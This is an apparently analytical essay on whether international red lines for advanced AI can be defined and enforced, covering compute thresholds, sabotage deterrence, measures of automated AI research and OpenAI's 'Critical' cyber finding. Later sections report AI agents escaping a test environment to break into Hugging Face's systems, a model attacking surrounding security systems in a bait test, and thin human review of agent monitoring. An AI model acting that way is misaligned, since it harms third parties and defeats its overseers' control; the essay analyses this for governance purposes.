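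*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, questions whether tracking chips would tell officials what they need to know. In its scenario, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage a project that turns out to be a national cloud service. Officials might also miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed few chips. The article's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose performance and low cost surprised Washington in January 2025.

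The first objection is stronger against guessing a rival's progress from its hardware than against drawing a line at undeclared hardware, because China could declare the cloud service. The second objection applies to both. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is less than half the European threshold but four times the maximum allowed under MIRI's draft.

### Forbidding harmless work

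A limit low enough to cover DeepSeek-R1 would also cover many other models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and a run of that size cost only about a million dollars. MIRI says that even the most advanced models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it. The draft would let people keep using existing models and could exempt work on medicine or self-driving cars, but Scher and colleagues accept that the world would miss out on useful systems and that industry and investors would lose money.

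The draft sets a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and better algorithms keep reducing that amount. A higher limit would give up fewer benefits and be easier to monitor, but it would leave a smaller margin if methods improve faster than expected. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. If the threefold annual improvement continued for five years, 16 chips could train a model that would take about 3,900 chips today. Hardware limits alone would then be incomplete, and extending them to ever smaller clusters would eventually mean monitoring home computers.

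The early limit also makes the threat behind it harder to believe. The draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military attacks on facilities being used to try to build superintelligence. But a run of 1.1 × 10^24 operations would resemble dozens that companies have already completed without disaster. A government would attack over such a run only if it feared that tolerating it would lead to much larger ones, and thought that no later limit would hold. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify being this firm. They also say that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government that doesn't share the fear can't easily convince others that it would fight.

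A threat against a secret cluster of 10,000 chips is easier to believe, because the secrecy is itself alarming. Registration also forbids much less. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft suggests that the United States and China could start by tracking chips at home, then tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. The first two stages would sacrifice few benefits, and two governments could adopt them while still disagreeing about how dangerous superintelligence is. But until they agreed on limits, a company could declare its chips, announce a dangerous run and lawfully carry it out.

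## Can fully automated AI research be a recognisable line?

Lines on chips and small training runs forbid a lot of harmless work because they lie far from the danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the sabotage proposal that MIRI criticised, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put the line closer to the danger. They expect states to deter each other from racing to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to disable any project that comes too close. Their main example of an activity to deter is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Companies are approaching full automation by degrees, and a developer could always keep one person in a nominal role, so the line is less sharp than "without human researchers" suggests. Other states could recognise it only if it were tied to something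 narrower, such as a large training run that nobody had approved.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The enforcer disables a rival's project before it is finished, rather than waiting to be attacked. In MIRI's summary, the attacks could begin with covert sabotage and escalate through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities.

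Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, security at most companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and Khoja single out automated research because it could turn a small lead into a large one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, a gap that would hardly let either country dominate the other. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed AI doing a decade of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja also fear that the developer would lose control of systems that were designing their own successors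 with little supervision, which would threaten its allies as well as its rivals.

A line at automated research also lets a developer that respects it keep something it would risk by crossing. Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation objected that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. This objection is strong against a threat that covers all work on advanced AI, but weaker here, because a developer that kept people in charge of its research could keep its data centres and go on improving its models.

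Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts the chance that such threats or attacks will slow American AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack AI projects seriously enough to cause the delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. One of his reasons for doubting an attack is that China would have no clear red line to act on.

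### How close companies are to automating research

Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with a nuclear attack, which a government can see coming and knows it must answer. They ask what level of AI development would be too much for China if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. In a footnote, they say that for states outside the official nuclear powers the line is building a bomb, which they call quite clear and visible. Iran's programme suggests that this line is neither, so the contrast with AI is smaller than they make it. But MIRI's objection about salami tactics still applies. David Abecassis, who wrote the objection, expects the help AI gives researchers to grow smoothly.

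Hendrycks and Khoja reply that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were engineering the next generation entirely on their own. That may be so, but an enforcer also has to recognise the first case that crosses the line, which will look much like cases just short of it. The presence of a huge fleet is no longer enough to identify that case. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The enforcer would therefore have to judge whether the AIs were working "entirely on their own".

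Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) to measure how far its models have taken over AI research. The paper divides this research into more than sixty tasks.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
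| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a broad request | Supervise, correct and approve the results |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

When Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" a piece of work, it means level 4. By Anthropic's count, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, an average rise of more than four percentage points a month. No point in that rise stood out as a place for a limit. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

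In *Research acceleration*, a post of September 2026, OpenAI announced a milestone rather than a percentage. It said it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the company's research priorities. The announcement was a discrete event, but the underlying ability had been growing for some time, and OpenAI chose how to define the milestone and when to announce it.

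Both companies measured themselves. Anthropic worked from Slack messages and other internal records, and has acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". Anthropic's earlier attempt to judge its progress shows how weak such evidence can be. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had based its conclusion that the risk was very low mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. By then, most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models.

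Basing a red line on these ratings would make them even less reliable. Nobody punishes Anthropic for a high score now, but if a score of 50 percent could bring an attack on its data centres, the company would have a strong reason to describe the same work as "collaborates" instead of "leads". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its research spending between staff and capital such as computers. The spending split would be harder to manipulate than a rating because auditors could check it against accounts, but the share spent on capital would still rise gradually.

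### Is zero human involvement a natural stopping place?

The level 5 figure is different because it is still zero. A rule that no research task may reach level 5 would be as simple as "no gas", and there is some reason to think the last bit of human work matters more than the rest.

If people's part of the research takes a share h of the time the whole used to take, and AI does everything else instantly, research can go at most 1/h times as fast as before. The limit is ten times the old speed when h is 10 percent and a hundred times when h is 1 percent. At zero, people no longer limit the speed, although experiments still take time to run. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up computers by improving only one part of the work. The Decoder mentions the law in connection with Anthropic, where human code review has already become the bottleneck.

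The line is incomplete because, by the same formula, a developer that cut the human share to 1 percent could work up to a hundred times as fast while truthfully saying that people were still involved. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report on similar grounds, for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up a lot before it was fully automated.

The first task to reach level 5 might also be trivial. Epoch AI's list includes maintaining large clusters of chips, and no government would attack because a program had replaced a failing machine without human approval. Enforcers would have to decide which tasks counted. They would also have to interpret Epoch's definition of level 5 as "little or no human involvement". Because "little" is a matter of degree, they would again have to choose a threshold, which a standard of zero involvement was supposed to make unnecessary.

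### Would rivals notice in time?

Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis believes automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but his essay for MIRI warns only that there might be too little time to respond. They reply that, in most projections, this would take months to years. Delaney also thinks a process that long would probably give China time to respond. These are all forecasts of something that has never happened, and a government planning an attack would have to rely on one of them.

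Even several months might not give a rival much time to respond. If the process took six months, and the rival's spies needed three to be sure of what was happening and its leaders one to agree on a response, it would have two left for the attack, and it might need more than one attempt. Abecassis points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI developers can also restore a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. Abecassis describes two series of tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down without stopping either, though he admits that the sample is limited.

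The larger doubt is whether a rival could tell that research had become fully automated. A data centre uses much the same power whether people or AI systems choose the experiments. In his AI Frontiers critique, Jason Ross Arnold adds that an intelligence service would have to follow at least a dozen American companies, many with several sites. He also warns of attempts to make progress look slower than it is.

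A spy with access to a company's internal messages might do better, since Anthropic built its own index partly from such messages. But the spy could use the same access to steal the technology, so a company has good reasons to keep spies out even if it doesn't plan to cross any line. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection against sabotage as a warning sign when it comes with a refusal to negotiate. Such protection is weak evidence of automated research, because companies also need to guard against thieves and other criminals.

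*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since an enforcer needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with the spying they already do and improve their information over time. They add that inspections could also support earlier red lines if automated research turns out to be too late. This brings them quite close to MIRI, which wanted earlier lines from the start.

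Arnold's greatest fear is that poor information will push each side to strike first. A government that suspects its rival of being close to superintelligence can wait for better evidence and risk being dominated, or it can attack and risk a war over a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the line would work, because the enforcer would still be acting on the same poor information.

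### Can a vague line be enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja's second defence is that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested this by taking down the power grid. Laws use words like "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO countries. Nobody has defined exactly what one would have to do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it were sure that nothing would happen.

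In each of these examples, one party can decide alone whether the line has been crossed. An American president can order a nuclear strike, a country can defend its own airspace, and a court can rule on what was reasonable, giving everyone the same ruling to follow. The examples are evidence that a vague threat can work when there is a single enforcer, but they don't show that several enforcers could act together on such a threat.

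One government could carry out secret sabotage alone, but cutting off a country's supply of advanced chips would take several, because the key plants and machines are in different countries. Each would have to judge whether the research was fully automated and whether the others would say so too, which is the problem that Hoffman and colleagues model. The governments might well disagree even with the same evidence. *When AI Builds AI* reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Participants thought that highly automated research could, in some scenarios, lead to systems posing extreme risks, but disagreed about how likely this was. According to the report, some people see AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

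A single government can have the same trouble. Suppose an attack needs the agreement of the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the president's advisers, and each has a 70 percent chance of concluding that the line has been crossed. If they judge independently, all three will agree only 34 percent of the time. If the act is so clear that each has a 95 percent chance of recognising it, the figure rises to 86 percent. Real officials read the same reports and influence each other, so the difference between the two cases would probably be smaller. Even a 34 percent chance of losing a data centre might deter a cautious developer, so a vague threat can have some value, but it is likely to fail against a developer that presses on while the other side argues.

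Ambiguity can also deter a state trying to enforce a red line. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. China would run that risk if it tried to disable an American superintelligence project with a cyberattack, so the vague threat that protects the American power grid could also protect the project.

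Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer in the escalation ladder. They and Delaney argue that, if all else fails, the first small attacks will show the target that it has crossed a line. An enforcer could then meet small advances with small responses, as Schelling recommended. But the target has to know that it has been attacked and why. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that sabotage can work without anyone knowing who did it. That is true if the aim is only to break something, but a developer whose training run fails for unknown reasons will look for a bug and won't learn which kind of research to avoid.

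The enforcer could explain itself in private, and Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks between governments to clarify vague lines, but such an understanding depends on the people who reached it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that a government's aims can change when its personnel change, which makes it hard for the United States to promise never to use powerful AI to crush a rival. A private understanding about how much automation is too much would be at least as fragile, because a new government could reinterpret it without openly breaking a promise.

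### Removing human approval

On Epoch AI's scale, the clearest difference between levels 4 and 5 is that at level 4 a person approves the results. Dropping that approval is an act, so it could be a red line, but outsiders can't easily tell when approvals have stopped. Enforcers would first have to require that a named person approve certain decisions and record each one. A missing approval would then be a violation in itself, much like an undeclared enrichment plant.

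One decision they could choose is the direction of the research. Giving up this decision would come close to handing over the research as a whole, but it is the hardest one to define. Research involves choices at every level, from the company's goals for the year to the next experiment, and nobody could require a signature for all of them. Managers and researchers would know who was really choosing. Outside evaluators might know too. Anthropic plans to place some inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A foreign government would need a spy, a whistleblower or an evaluator it trusted to find out.

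The change would be easy to disguise. A manager could approve the goal of making the next model better at programming and leave every later choice to the AI system. Or the system could send her 200 proposals in an eight-hour day. She would have less than two and a half minutes for each, but the records would show that a person had approved them all.

A rule against letting an AI system start training runs would be easier to define and check, because a run has a beginning and leaves a record on the machines. The owner of the data centre, which may be a separate cloud company, can see which account started it. Inspectors could see it too if developers had to give notice of large runs, as MIRI's draft treaty would require. The rule would still need a minimum size, since an AI agent doing research may have to start many small runs a day. It would also have to cover restarts. Epoch AI's list of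 research tasks includes fixing a run that is going wrong, and an agent that did this by stopping the run and relaunching it with new settings might have started a new one.

The simplest way for a developer to disguise fully automated research would be to have a person start a run that an AI system has designed and will supervise. A developer could also have someone approve a monthly allotment of compute and let the system allocate it without further approval. Requiring separate approval for each large run would prevent the second method. Requiring an outside inspector's signature as well would make approvals harder to forge, but an inspector can only confirm that someone approved the run, not that that person understood it.

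The third possibility, letting a system alter its successor without review, is closest to what enforcers fear. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic intends its measurements to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor fully autonomously. A company's software records usually show who proposed and who accepted a change to the code, so staff and resident evaluators could check for violations, but inspectors who counted chips would not detect them. The rule would also have to define an alteration, because a model can shape its successor by changing code, writing training material or grading the successor's answers.

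A reviewer could approve changes that she hadn't read, or had read only in a summary by another AI system. Companies have a reason to let this happen, since careful review slows the research. Anthropic's monitoring of its agents is already mostly automated. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes place, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. This monitoring is separate from the approval of finished work, and having people read so few transcripts may be a sensible use of their time. But a company could say that humans oversee its agents whether its employees read 50 transcripts a week or five.

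Evaluators could test whether reviews were real by planting faulty changes and counting how many the reviewers caught. They could also compare the number of approvals with the hours reviewers had worked. Someone who approved 400 substantial changes in an eight-hour day would have spent an average of 72 seconds on each. These tests would expose the worst cases, but carelessness is again a matter of degree, and two governments could disagree about how many missed faults make an approval worthless. Governments could more easily agree about a forged signature or a large training run that nobody had approved, if someone inside the company was willing to report it.

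## Could declared tests, deployments or danger findings be the line?

Outsiders can learn of some events in AI development without a spy or a whistleblower. For example, a company may announce that a model has become dangerous, or release it, or the company's AI agents may break into someone else's computers. Governments can also agree to forbid a use of AI and object when one of them goes ahead. Such events are easier to recognise than a slow rise in test scores, so an enforcer could threaten consequences for any of them. But a developer can often avoid the event without removing the danger, most easily by not running the test that would reveal it. Refusing a compulsory test would probably be a better line.

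### How a score becomes a danger level

Since late 2023, several AI companies have published commitments about what they will do when a model becomes able to do something very harmful. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such an ability a tripwire. Under an if-then commitment, a company whose model has the ability must have certain protections in place, and it will delay the model if they are not ready.

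Karnofsky sketched six tripwires, including the ability to advise a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research. He looked for abilities with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He set the bar this high because delaying a useful model also delays its benefits.

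These abilities grow by degrees, and the companies' early definitions set no sharp cutoff. Google's depended on whether a model was "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and OpenAI's on whether it gave "meaningfully improved assistance". To apply such a definition, a company runs tests, and somebody then judges whether the results reach the named level.

Most of the tests were also far easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't answer questions about pathogens can't guide an amateur through building a weapon, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence of danger. Karnofsky therefore wanted to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could practically run. The model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could show that it lacked the dangerous ability,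 and he thought the company should act as if the model might well have it.

A limit eval is more like an act than a score is, because an amateur either finishes the task or doesn't. But one amateur might be unusually skilled, so a serious trial would need several. If three out of ten succeeded, the company would have to decide whether three was enough to cross the line.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

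On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, which defines its danger levels, a model reaches this level by meeting either of two conditions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the first is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

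Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a newer version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

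This evidence is alarming, but OpenAI still had to interpret it, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Its conclusion seems reasonable to me, though another company with the same results could have kept its model at "High", the level below.

OpenAI had already acted on a weaker finding, announced on 7 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. From 7 August, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools.

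The framework's wording on the Critical level sounds like a red line that OpenAI drew for itself. As quoted by the campaigners behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. By the time OpenAI called Astra Critical, it had decided that its safeguards were good enough. Four days before the finding, on 28 August, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, and it announced the finding together with its release plans.

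So OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted them, wrote the conditions for carrying on and judged that it had met them. The process still had some effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stricter security brought great cost and delays to the company's research, and that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors. But a rival government could check very little of this, and would have to take OpenAI's word that the new safeguards worked.

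Anthropic's experience suggests that such promises are weakest when competition is strongest. The company had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden while its rivals carry on, much like a government that imposes sanctions alone.

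A danger finding can therefore serve as a red line only if someone other than the developer imposes the consequence and applies the same rule to the developer's rivals. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also give every developer a reason not to make the finding.

### Release, internal use and published weights

Customers, journalists and foreign governments notice when a company releases a model, but a release can happen in stages. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to cyber defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also planned to make a version without those abilities broadly available, but on 1 September it would not say when, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A rule could define release as the first use by anyone outside the company,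 but a developer could avoid the rule by hiring its testers as contractors.

The larger weakness of a line at release is that a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that another, which played a key role, had never been released and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. A ban on releasing dangerous models would not have covered the unreleased model.

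Internal deployment may also matter more than public release for the balance between rivals, because a company whose model can do AI research benefits as soon as its own staff start using it. A severe penalty for public release could make this worse, since the company could keep its best model internal and use it to build the next one.

A line at internal deployment would cover these cases, but outsiders would struggle to see anyone cross it. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to know more than the developer, and OpenAI itself did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week afterwards. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the runs it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

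Deployment inside a company is hard to define. One researcher tries an unfinished version of a model, then a team, then most of the staff. A rule might allow testing and require notice before anyone used the model for real work. But an engineer who asks a new model to fix a real bug, partly to see how well it does, is testing the model and using it for real work at the same time.

Publishing a model's weights is a more clear-cut act. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The file is either on the internet or it isn't, and a government can check by downloading it. The developer can't undo the publication, because other people will have copies. Some of Astra's protections are separate systems that examine requests and stop suspicious activity, and somebody running a copy of the weights could leave those systems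 out.

Because publication can't be undone, an enforcer has a strong reason to prevent it but much less reason to punish it afterwards. Bombing a data centre would not recover any copies, and could at most make the enforcer's next threat more believable. The threat would have to work the first time, and a developer can publish a file without any visible preparation.

A ban on publishing weights would also have to specify which weights it covers. "No published weights" would be as simple as "no gas", but developers have been publishing weights for years, so nobody would expect an enforcer to act on that rule now. A ban limited to models at the Critical level would again depend on a danger finding, which a developer that wanted to publish could avoid making.

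A thief could also post the weights of a model whose owner had followed every rule. Karnofsky counts strong protection against theft among the safeguards that may take a lot of advance planning. An enforcer might therefore do better to require that protection early, and treat its absence as the violation, than to wait until the weights are posted.

### Do incidents move people more than scores?

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 allows a rough comparison between its responses to improving models and to a break-in. In February it released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity, and as its models kept improving, it strengthened its safeguards with each launch. It responded much more abruptly to the break-in at Hugging Face. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks,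 it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI's explanations show that it had more than one reason to slow down, so this seems to be only limited support for the idea that people respond more to events than to rising quantities.

| OpenAI's response | What the company connects it with |
|---|---|
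| Stronger cyber safeguards at each launch | Successive, more capable models |
| Immediate stop to risky runs in research clusters | The break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The break-in in one account, the break-in and early evidence about Astra in another |
| Monitoring of all use of Astra with tools | The finding of 7 August |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | The break-in and the evidence about Astra |

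Only the immediate stop can clearly be attributed to the break-in alone. Even then, the drama of the event may not have been the reason. The break-in showed OpenAI that its agents could escape an environment meant to contain them, and even a company that didn't care about appearances would have wanted to fix that before running more agents.

The rising scores may also have made the break-in more frightening. If a much weaker model had gotten into another company's systems, OpenAI might have treated it as a software fault. OpenAI was also responding to a discrete event with Astra, since it tightened its rules on the day it decided it could not rule out the Critical level. One company's reaction to one incident can't separate these explanations. A fair comparison would need many incidents, along with test results that were equally worrying but caused no harm.

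An incident has one advantage over a danger finding as a trigger for a red line, since the victim has its own evidence and less reason than the developer to keep quiet. But a developer does not choose to have an accident, so a threat can prevent one only by making the developer more careful. The threat might also lead the developer to hide break-ins that the victim has not noticed.

Waiting for an incident also means ignoring earlier warnings. After July, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the evaluation into a test with bait, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of runs, and Astra in none. If the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no attempt by Sol in ten runs would be less than one in 3,000. The test was artificial and OpenAI designed it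 with the break-in in mind, so the figure doesn't show how often Sol would do this in normal use. But a test like this before July might have revealed the problem without a victim.

The worst incidents are useless as triggers, because an enforcer's threat to respond to a catastrophe can't deter a developer who doesn't expect one.

### What governments have agreed to forbid

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control (The White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

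The statement concerns a simple kind of act, but it is not a red line, because neither government threatened a response. They also did not explain how anyone could check compliance. An AI system could still interpret the warning of an attack, choose the targets and recommend a launch, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. The promise required little sacrifice, because neither leader had much to gain by giving up the decision.

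Others wanted governments to go further. In March 2024, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of meetings between leading scientists, urged countries to enforce red lines through their own laws and international cooperation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

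The campaign offers examples of possible lines but doesn't endorse any. A ban on letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons would forbid a recognisable act. So would a ban on systems that copy themselves without human authorisation, at least if the rule said what counted as authorisation. A ban on large-scale manipulation by systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" would require somebody to choose a measure and a number. Not endorsing specific lines probably helped the campaign attract signatures, but governments still have to choose them.

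They will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 21 November 2026 a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed only to keep working until 2028 on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Four days later a UN committee approved a much milder text by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the text affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, and that both the United States and the European Union objected. By then the UN secretary-general was asking for safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That year would end well after the campaign's deadline.

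Washington and Beijing have made a little more progress with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost the same, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

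Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed on a limit. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the limit in three ways: humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The first version would apply to a drone choosing how to fly around a hill, while the third might apply only to the order that starts a campaign.

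Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how it would monitor or enforce the agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, which is broader still. The 2024 statement covered a single decision and left little doubt about which one. The new agreement covers much more of what people fear, but it gives each government more room to argue that it has kept its word. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

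None of these agreements limits the development of more capable AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two rivals can more easily agree to keep people involved in decisions they already meant to make themselves than agree to give up a lead or the hope of gaining one.

The incident channel could become useful for enforcement if the governments set a deadline for reporting. Failing to report a serious break-in within three days, for example, would be a recognisable act. But the governments would have to define "serious", and a developer can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. In July, OpenAI would have missed a three-day deadline by several days without hiding anything. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying, which would leave plenty of time to report.

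### When a declaration has a price

OpenAI tested Astra and published what it found voluntarily. It had its own reasons for wanting to know, and the finding led to some delay, extra monitoring and a more limited release. The announcement may even have helped OpenAI by showing customers how capable the model was. This doesn't show that a company would make the same announcement if it could lead to a government ban or sabotage by a foreign state.

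Suppose a danger finding would delay a model by F months, refusing to test it would cost R months, and the developer puts the chance of a finding at q. If we ignore the value of what it would learn, the developer takes the test only if

qF < R.

If developers lose nothing by refusing to test, any chance of a finding is a reason to refuse. Suppose instead that a developer loses six months if a test leads to a finding and three months if it refuses to test. A developer that sees a 30 percent chance of a finding expects to lose 1.8 months by testing, so it tests, while one that sees a 90 percent chance expects to lose 5.4 months, so it refuses. The three-month penalty would get the developers with the safest models to test, but not the ones that worry the enforcer most. To get those developers to test as well, the penalty for refusing has to be at least as large as the penalty for a finding.

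A developer that skips formal tests can still learn a lot about its model just by using it, whereas a state that hasn't tested its bomb may be unsure that it works. The developer's engineers may know that the model can break into a hardened system and still truthfully say that no formal test has shown this.

An enforcer could deal with this by adopting the standard OpenAI used in August and treating a model as dangerous unless tests rule the danger out. A developer that refused to test would then face the same delay as one with a bad result, so testing could only help it. The rule would need to set when the test must happen, such as at the end of any training run above a registered size, because otherwise the developer could keep postponing it.

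A compulsory test can still be a poor one. A developer can choose easy tasks for reassurance when the danger is remote, but once the result has consequences for the developer, it can also choose tasks it expects the model to fail. It can give the model too little time, or withhold a tool that an attacker would have. The enforcer therefore has to specify the test, and somebody other than the developer should probably run it.

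Outside evaluators would need a version of the model that attempts the tasks they set. OpenAI's published results from testing Astra on the V8 flaws came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, not the one most users were to get. An evaluator who tested only the public version might find that it refused most of the tasks, and so learn little about its abilities. Yet an unrestricted version is the one a company would least like to give a foreign inspector, and a report on how it broke into a browser would be useful to any intelligence service.

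Each government might instead appoint evaluators for its own companies and tell the other only the verdict. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would help, because each side could learn what the other means by a failed test. But neither would see the other's tests, and each has a reason to find its own models safe.

As with hardware inspections, a developer can partly refuse, for example by supplying last month's model or allowing only two hours of testing. The rule would have to state which version the evaluators get, with what tools and for how long, and set a date after which anything missing counts as a refusal. Disputes would remain, for instance over whether an outage was genuine, but a second appointment could settle most of them, and they would be narrower than disputes over whether a model can attack "many" critical systems.

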